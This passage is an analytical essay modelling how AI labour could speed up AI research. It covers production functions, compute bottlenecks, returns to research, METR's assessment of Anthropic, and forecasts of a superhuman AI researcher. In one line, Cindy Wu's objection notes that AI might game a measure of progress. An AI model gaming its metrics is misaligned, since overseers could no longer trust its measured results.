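Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30-fold, far short of a thousandfold. The exponents are uncertain too. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. With a thousandfold rise in labour, progress would be 126 times as fast in the first case and 8 times as fast in the second. The formula is also for serial labour. If the extra labour is parallel, the powers of 0.5 and 0.75 used earlier reduce the 45-fold gain to 7-fold or 17-fold.

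Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If training runs kept growing at their normal rate, algorithmic progress at 45 times the normal pace would make AI progress as a whole about 30 times as fast.

### When the scarcer input sets a ceiling

In Greenblatt's formula, labour can substitute for compute without limit. Inference Magazine gives the counterexample of a cotton mill, where automating the weaving can't raise output if the packaging machine is already running at full capacity. Experiments, which need compute, may limit AI research in the same way.

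A more general formula covers both possibilities. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily one input can replace the other. (Tadepalli's $\sigma$, used earlier, is about replacing one research task with another.) At $\sigma = 1$ this becomes Greenblatt's formula. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a weight of 0.45 on compute, for example, it simplifies to

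$$F = \frac{1}{0.45/K + 0.55/L}$$

A thousandfold rise in $L$ gives $1/(0.45 + 0.00055)$, or about 2.2. Unlimited labour would give almost the same result, because the compute term stays at 0.45.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 11 | 24 |
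| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 45 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 380 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 1 gives progress about 1.6 times as fast as an elasticity of 0.8 does. With a thousand times the labour, the ratio is about four, and it keeps growing as labour increases. Experience with today's increases in research labour is therefore a poor guide to what a billion researchers could do.

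Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to compute. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run near the scale of the largest models, which have become more expensive as models have grown. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible for $\sigma$ but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour produces no extra progress without extra experiments.

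The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed fraction means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

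*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the strict view that algorithms improve only through experiment compute. On this assumption, halving the growth in compute also halves the growth in time horizons. Under OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. An appendix adds labour to the model and finds that the main equation stays the same as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. Historically, their growth rates have been roughly similar, so the record provides little evidence of what either could achieve alone.

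### What a doubled pace implies about labour

Researchers can also use a production function in reverse, to infer how much labour produced an observed pace of progress. Cotra did this with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and got the tenfold labour uplift mentioned earlier. The calculation has three steps.

1. **From overall progress to software.** Cotra assumes that AI speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute. Suppose software normally supplies two units of progress for every one from compute. Doubling the total from three units to six, with compute still supplying one, requires five from software, or 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
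2. **From software to labour.** If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5, and the required labour is the square of the software speed-up. That gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to compensate for this at the old pace, but it can't keep up with the new one, so AI has to supply more labour every month merely to hold the pace steady. After several months of this, Cotra puts the uplift at perhaps 10.

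Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and each step magnifies errors in the one before. Most of METR's team would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3-fold or 3-fold. With software supplying two-thirds of normal progress, software progress would then be 1.45 or 4 times as fast. Squaring those multiples gives 2.1 or 16 times the labour.

The exponent matters just as much. Under Greenblatt's main formula, doubling overall progress takes 5.3 times the labour, and under his alternatives it takes 3.7 or 21 times. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8 times. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Staff had reported a fourfold uplift, so that implies about 40 times.

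For 40 times the labour to only double the speed of progress, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, and in his main formula that much labour would make progress over five times as fast. But the disagreement may be as much about the survey as about the formula. If an answer of "4x" corresponds to an uplift of 1.5, which is close to what Greenblatt believed at the time, then "40x" needn't mean 40 either.

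### Whether research compute grew too

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute went on growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably didn't. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and a sensible company gives them more chips to test them on. If AI multiplies labour by $k$ and the company multiplies research compute by $k$ as well, Greenblatt's formula gives

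$$k^{0.55} \times k^{0.45} = k$$

The credit then splits 55% to labour and 45% to compute. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves the other 20% unexplained.

Tadepalli's assumption would also reduce the labour uplift required. If compute rose in proportion to labour, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would take only 2 to 3 times the labour, not counting the extra needed as ideas get harder to find. Kwa's estimate of 2.8, from Anthropic's code records, falls within that range, but the staff's own figure of 12 is far above it.

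METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but research compute is a different quantity. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, say that before a model's final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that they never release. By one estimate, final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A company could double its experiments without releasing bigger models.

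One of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. This supports half of Tadepalli's argument, because it suggests that researchers wanted more chips, but it doesn't show that they got them.

The argument is weakest on the price of compute. Extra chips for research must be bought or diverted from customers or the next training run, and each additional one is likely to cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds both implausible. Such slow adjustment does seem unlikely for a company whose managers think about little else, but the rise in compute costs is harder to dismiss when demand for AI output is growing several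 times as fast as the capacity to supply it.

Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made it worth buying, it is reasonable to credit AI with the progress from both the extra labour and the extra compute, since neither would have been there without AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But a forecast of what a billion AI researchers could do with a limited stock of chips needs the smaller share that comes from labour alone, because adding researchers doesn't automatically add compute.

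It also affects how much we can infer about bottlenecks from the doubled pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strictest views because labour had accelerated while compute had not. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$, labour alone can make software progress at most 2.2 times as fast, which is less than the 2.5 needed to double overall progress. But if research compute also accelerated, that ceiling would have risen, and the strictest views would not be ruled out. Even assuming it didn't, Davidson thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

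#### Evidence that would settle it

Anthropic's records of its research compute since 2024 would settle most of the disagreement. Cotra's larger uplift is the better estimate if that compute kept growing at its old rate after October 2025, while Tadepalli is right if it rose to two or three times what the old trend would have given. Anthropic has started to report how it divides its compute, but those figures would show a change only when compared with figures from before the acceleration.

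Data on how companies divide their research spending would help to estimate the exponents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With an exponent of one-third, a thousandfold rise in research labour would make software progress only ten times as fast. Companies don't publish these shares, and the spread of AI agents has probably changed them.

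The best evidence would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

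Doublings may be too small to be informative, however, because doubling the labour multiplies the pace by 1.46 with Greenblatt's formula and 1.38 with the ceiling example, and no manager could judge that difference by feel. Ten times the labour gives a clearer difference, with multipliers of 3.5 and 2.0. The Gemini researcher's guess was also about a tenfold increase, though in compute. The guess was that this would make the programme five times faster, which implies an exponent of 0.7 on compute, the top of Greenblatt's range.

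### More AI researchers or more experiments

A developer can use the same chip to run an AI researcher or to run an experiment. When OpenAI's o3 was new, Inference Magazine guessed very roughly that AI companies use 60% of their compute for customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If experiments limit research, every chip that runs an AI researcher makes the shortage worse. The magazine concludes that a system whose ideas are no better than the best people's isn't worth running at all.

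An example shows when that follows. Suppose a company has 2,500 human researchers and enough research chips to run 50,000 AI researchers, each exactly as good as a person, if it ran no experiments. The pace of progress then depends on how it divides the chips:

| Share of research chips that run AI researchers | Pace, Greenblatt's formula | Pace, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Pace, experiments strictly limiting |
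|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The magazine's conclusion holds only in the last column, where people already have more good ideas than the chips can test. In the other two, running some AI researchers is a good use of chips, even though none is better than a person. The best share of chips to give them is a little over half with Greenblatt's formula, but about a sixth with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a company that devoted three-quarters of its chips to AI researchers would halve its progress.

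In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI evidently thinks the extra labour from these models is worth more than the experiments it displaces. This is evidence against the strictest view, though some of the models may be doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

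Better judgement changes the figures in every column, because it gets more out of each experiment. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage on *TasteVal* carried over to a company's real research, a few such systems would be worth running even where experiments were the only constraint.

### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at that rate only because the industry increased its number of researchers by about 7% a year.

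AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Researchers can make each discovery only once. Other improvements have a natural limit. If programs running on AI chips already use half the chips' capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a billion researchers working on those programs could at most double their speed.

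A one-off increase in labour therefore gives a burst of progress and then a lasting lead, but not a permanently faster pace. Cunningham and colleagues take both research effort and algorithmic efficiency to have grown about threefold a year, so that in the long run efficiency doubles once for each doubling of effort. In the simplest formula with that property, the growth rate is proportional to effort $R$ divided by the level of efficiency already reached, $A$:

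$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto \frac{R}{A}$$

Suppose a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 45 overnight, and effort then goes on growing threefold a year.

| Time since the increase | Pace compared with normal | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| at once | 45 times | none |
| 1 month | 9 times | 1.4 years |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 3.1 years |
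| eventually | normal | 3.5 years |

By the same method, the sudden arrival of a billion effective researchers, 100,000 times today's frontier AI workforce, would put AI software just under six years ahead of its old trend. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the lead is three or seven years, and with the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ it is about nine months. (All of this leaves out the possibility that better software produces still more AI researchers, which could keep the burst going.)

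Today's AI labour may also be better at easy improvements than at hard ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. More robots clear the low branches sooner, but only a taller robot, or a person on a ladder, can reach the rest. If this is right, some of the recent acceleration came from easy improvements, and adding more copies of the same model will produce less and less further progress.

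Some improvements may be out of reach until training runs get bigger, however much labour is added. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new model design saves 10% in small training runs but makes large ones four times as efficient. Researchers who can run only small experiments might discard it. Davidson guesses that this makes little difference in practice, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time.

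Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of explosive growth, objects more broadly that science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down even as individual scientists have become more productive. He expects AI to make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models will come to have similar ideas. The objection applies more strongly to a whole field than to AI efficiency, where a company can measure how much compute a new method saves.

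### Mathematics, software and laboratory science

Mathematicians need no laboratories and seldom have to wait for experiments, so the exponent on labour should be close to 1, and the main limits should be duplicated work and steps that must be done in sequence. If about 100,000 people do research in mathematics, which is a guess, a billion effective researchers would be 10,000 times as many. Raising 10,000 to the earlier powers of 0.5 and 0.75 to account for duplication implies that mathematics would initially move 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Proof-checking programs could keep up with much of this work, but people would find it harder to absorb the results or judge which of them mattered.

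Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI research has turned out to be more like mathematics than running a business, because models that can't yet manage a medium-sized internet company have already sped it up so much. But as Lorica points out, METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and such a speed-up would appear first on those tasks. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while improving much less at other valuable work.

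In ordinary software, tests often take seconds and cost almost nothing, so compute rarely limits experiments. Narayanan nevertheless reports that teams release software only moderately faster once AI writes nearly all their code, with no clear improvement for users. The remaining work is deciding what to build and judging whether it is any good. Unlike a billion coding agents, a billion effective researchers could do that work too.

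Laboratory science gains least from labour alone. If a medical project takes ten years, eight of them spent growing cells, running trials and following patients, it would still take eight years even if all the thinking became instantaneous. Linch similarly argues that the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

Extra researchers can still help by choosing better experiments. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds in trials, and better analysis beforehand raises that to three in ten, the same number of trials yields three times as many drugs. Inference Magazine quotes Amodei's forecast that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. Amodei is one of the more optimistic people in the field, and he expects this speed-up from AI systems at least as able as the best scientists.

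The magazine expects the number of experiments laboratories can run to be the main limit in robotics and chip research too. Chips matter most for the growth of AI, because better ones would ease the shortage of compute for experiments. AI researchers could simulate thousands of chip designs in a day, but a batch of advanced chips takes about three months to make before anyone can test it.

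## Whether AI research shortens its own doubling time

A projection with a constant doubling time leaves out the improvements that AI research makes to AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they can then improve the software again. If each round of improvement takes less time than the last, the doubling time will shrink.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all of the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed.

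### Why the threshold is 1

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing.

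Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the number of researchers is growing faster than the difficulty.

The returns to research, $r$, describe which of these happens. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If $A$ is efficiency and $W$ is all the research work to date, then $A$ grows in proportion to $W^r$. Doubling $A$ multiplies $W$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so

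$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

This ratio is below 1 when $r$ is above 1, and above 1 when $r$ is below 1. (The two versions of the example correspond to values of about 0.6 and 1.7.)

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 33 years |
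| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 17 months |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | under 3 months |

The last column shows the increase from 10,000 effective researchers to a billion, with no new chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guess that the doubling time would fall to a month or two once AI did all the research. The table uses one month. Even with $r$ at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before the slowdown became severe.

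With $r$ at 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 82 days, which can't happen. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord explains that such infinities require the time between an AI system and its improved successor to shrink towards zero. If that time has a fixed minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord expects the acceleration to end when developers can't shorten the time any further.

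Training a frontier model takes months, so the need to retrain could slow progress early on. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could make a training run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model larger. They think retraining would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

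Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. This makes the model well suited to counting researchers. Ord regards it as a lower bound of sorts, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

### How researchers estimate the returns

When research input grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate. The returns are then a ratio of two growth rates:

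$$r = \frac{\text{doublings of efficiency per year}}{\text{doublings of research input per year}}$$

If efficiency doubles twice a year while the number of researchers doubles once, $r$ is 2. Most estimates use the number of people in a field as the research input. They come from very different kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
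| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |

Tadepalli cites the language-model estimate and the range for chess. The other figures are from Eth and Davidson, who also make a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general. They base this on the typical class of algorithm becoming 28% more efficient each year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7%.

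Eth and Davidson estimate that $r$ might double once they count improvements made after a model's main training, which multiply the gains from better training. It might double again if they include new abilities, which the estimates also leave out. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But these gains happened while computing power was growing, and researchers used the extra chips to run more and larger experiments. With the number of chips fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

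Each of these adjustments is large enough to move $r$ from one side of 1 to the other, and none of them has been measured. Eth and Davidson give reasons why a fixed stock of chips might not stop progress. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

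#### Narrow tasks and short periods

Sceptics of the 2025 argument objected that solving logic problems or recognising images is much narrower than doing research. The machine-learning evidence covered only ten years for image recognition and four for reinforcement learning. According to the survey that supplied the figures, all its estimates had serious methodological flaws.

One reply is that narrow problems may run out of improvements sooner than broad ones. A draughts program can be improved in only so many ways, so low returns there would be weak evidence about general AI. The newer estimate for language models also answers part of the objection, since it covers the kind of system that would do the research. Its range of 1.1 to 3.2 is above 1.

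The objection about short periods is harder to answer, because a few years of data from a young field can't show how quickly returns fall as easy improvements run out. The language-model data also comes from years when computing power was growing very fast.

### The loop while people still do part of the work

The threshold of 1 for $r$ applies once AI does all the research. For the present, when people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to get the strength of the loop:

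$$\text{strength} = r \times e \times c$$

$c$ is how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient, and $e$ is how much research effort rises with each point of capability. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if their product is above 1.

They take $r$ to be 1, based on the matching threefold growth in efficiency and research input. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate $c$ at 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute. So $e$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, meaning each additional point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the loop would be strong enough.

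The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which puts the strength of the loop at 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and labour is only one input to research. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and the later staff polls at Anthropic suggest the same. If uplift really rose from 4 to 12 between April and October 2026, the gain passed 15% a point unless the models improved by more than seven points in those six months. The polls are too imprecise to settle this, but they show that the answer could change quickly.

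A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up research. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, and $\ell$ is the strength of the loop, software progress in this model eventually becomes at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\ell}$$

times as fast as it would be without the loop. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that a loop exists, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding people and chips.

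#### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below 0.56. If the other two numbers are unchanged, AI made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times.

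Naam also argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks later, doesn't show runaway growth either, but a doubled pace is more than a loop as weak as Naam's would normally produce. By the formula above, loop strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 add only 11% and 25% to the pace, although larger training runs would add more by making the AI researchers more capable. Faster growth in research compute, which Tadepalli suspects at Anthropic, could explain part of the difference. By the autumn, the loop was most likely stronger than Naam's estimate but still too weak to sustain itself.

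### Why efficiency and capability need separate estimates

Eth and Davidson combine gains in AI's efficiency and capability into one number. They count a new ability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's output as much as doubling the number of copies would. Tadepalli argues that efficiency and capability can't replace each other, because efficiency increases the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, while capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. On this view, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

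If only efficiency improves, the number of AI copies keeps growing, but people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks. The 240,000 AI workers in the earlier calculation already count as 240,000 effective researchers when they can do 96% of the tasks, and being able to do every task would not raise that number.

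Tadepalli therefore estimates two returns, and the outcome depends on the lower one. The return for efficiency is the logarithm of the 2.5-fold yearly gain described earlier divided by the logarithm of yearly staff growth at frontier developers, about 2.4-fold. This gives $0.92/0.86$, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Estimating the return for capability is harder because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The lengths of 96 METR tasks suggest that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for just under half of the growth in horizons, and larger training runs for the rest. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

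This assumes that research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tests, and that length is what makes a task hard for AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic figures that allow a rough check of this. AI led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. At the growth rate Tadepalli uses, horizons should have doubled about 1.4 times in those six months, moving over 70% of the human-only work to AI. If the human-only share instead shrinks as slowly as it did at Anthropic, the return for capability falls to about 0.8. "Led" may be a stricter standard than Tadepalli's, and six months at one company is little evidence. Still, capability may be less safely above the threshold than 3.45 suggests.

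Tadepalli varies all the inputs within their plausible ranges across 200,000 simulations. The returns to capability and efficiency both exceed 1 in 49% of them, only capability's does in 37%, only efficiency's in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Both returns exceed 1 in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

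#### What developers do with their compute

Research input, the denominator of these ratios, is also uncertain. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count chips and assume that total input triples each year. Combining Tadepalli's efficiency gain with that tripling lowers the return for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.84.

The largest gap in the data is the compute developers use to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues leave OpenAI's 100-fold increase in this compute out of their estimate because it probably still made up a small share of spending. Suppose this compute grows 100-fold in a year while every other input grows threefold. $r$ then falls from 1 to 0.97 if this compute makes up 1% of research spending, and to 0.76 if it makes up 10%.

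However, so much extra input should also have sped up efficiency gains, and the threefold figure for those gains is from 2024, before AI agents did much research. Dividing old gains by new inputs makes the returns look too low. A fair estimate needs both figures from the same period, and even then the ratio is reliable only when growth is steady, which it hasn't been recently. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including their spending on each input and their own estimates of efficiency growth.

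### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher

Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project updated their forecasts on November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of such a researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

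Most of the methods leave out this feedback loop and extend a recent trend. Extending the growth in models' research taste (their skill at choosing what to investigate) gives July or September 2027. Another method uses the increase in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gives July or December 2027, depending on when AI began to make a real difference.

Their main model does include the loop. It simulates many possible futures, and in each one AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. After METR's report, they kept only the futures in which AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times normal by November 2026. In half of these, the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. The dates become later when they also require a pace of 1.2 times normal in May, because that rules out many of the fastest-growing futures.

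Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that high by November. The February date therefore comes from a small, unusual part of the simulations. A result this unexpected may also mean the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake without reaching a firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations are more convincing because they don't rely on these simulations, and they still put the date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

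The forecasts rely heavily on one assessment of one company. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to list its shares when the assessment came out. These circumstances are a reason to seek a second assessment, but they don't show that METR's estimate is too high.

The forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on $r$ being above 1, because the simpler methods give similar dates, but what happens afterwards does depend on it. In a simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues also use, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software progress alone can sustain an explosion.

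### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, without showing much ability to ask deep questions or start new fields. Patel thinks AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does, because developers mostly want methods that measurably work and care little about theory. If so, persistence and wide knowledge might be enough for AI to do AI research.

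Patel (2026) claims in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI researchers would compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. Those models are about six years apart. At the 13.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, six years come to more than 22 doublings. Fitting them into one year on a fixed stock of chips requires $r$ to stay at about 1.1 or higher if the first doubling takes one month, and about 1.35 or higher if it takes two. Both values are well within the range of published estimates, but that range also includes values too low for Patel's forecast to hold.

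One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that much of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argues that better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images and much else.

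Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. If AI speeds up only the engineering, the feedback loop from AI to AI research may produce only a brief acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each uses half the compute and AI can improve only one, reducing that one's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency.

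People who study the question closely still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would still leave ten years before 2050 for AI research to speed itself up.

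### What the loop does to the 2050 number

In practice the stock of chips will grow while AI does the research. The growth rate of AI labour is the growth rate of chips plus that of software efficiency, and efficiency grows $r$ times as fast as labour. If $r$ is below 1, labour therefore settles at a steady growth rate:

$$g_{\text{labour}} = \frac{g_{\text{chips}}}{1-r}$$

| Yearly growth in chips | Doubling time of labour, $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ |
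|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (recent rate) | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 1.4-fold (Nesov's slowdown) | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1.2-fold | 46 months | 23 months | 14 months |

When $r$ falls below 1, hardware again sets the pace of growth, but AI labour can still double two or three times as often as the chips do. Labour grows exactly as fast as the chips only when software has no improvements left and $r$ reaches zero. In three of the nine combinations, labour takes longer to double than the 17 months needed to get from 10,000 effective researchers to a billion by the end of 2050. All three have slow growth in chips.

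If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so a constant doubling time understates growth. For example, if $r$ is 1.2, the first doubling takes one month and no new chips are added, a 100,000-fold increase takes less than eight months, compared with 17 months at a constant doubling time.

Such a burst has to end, since there must be some limit to what software can get out of a chip. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all the research. They expect those systems to need far more computing to train than a human brain performs while a person grows up. This suggests a lot is left to gain, though nobody knows how many doublings are available.

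The number of doublings software gains before it reaches its limit matters more for the 2050 total than how quickly they happen. Suppose software gains ten doublings and chips grow 1.4-fold a year throughout. Chip growth alone would turn 10,000 effective researchers into about 32 million by the end of 2050. The ten software doublings would raise that to about 33 billion, whether they took three months or ten years.
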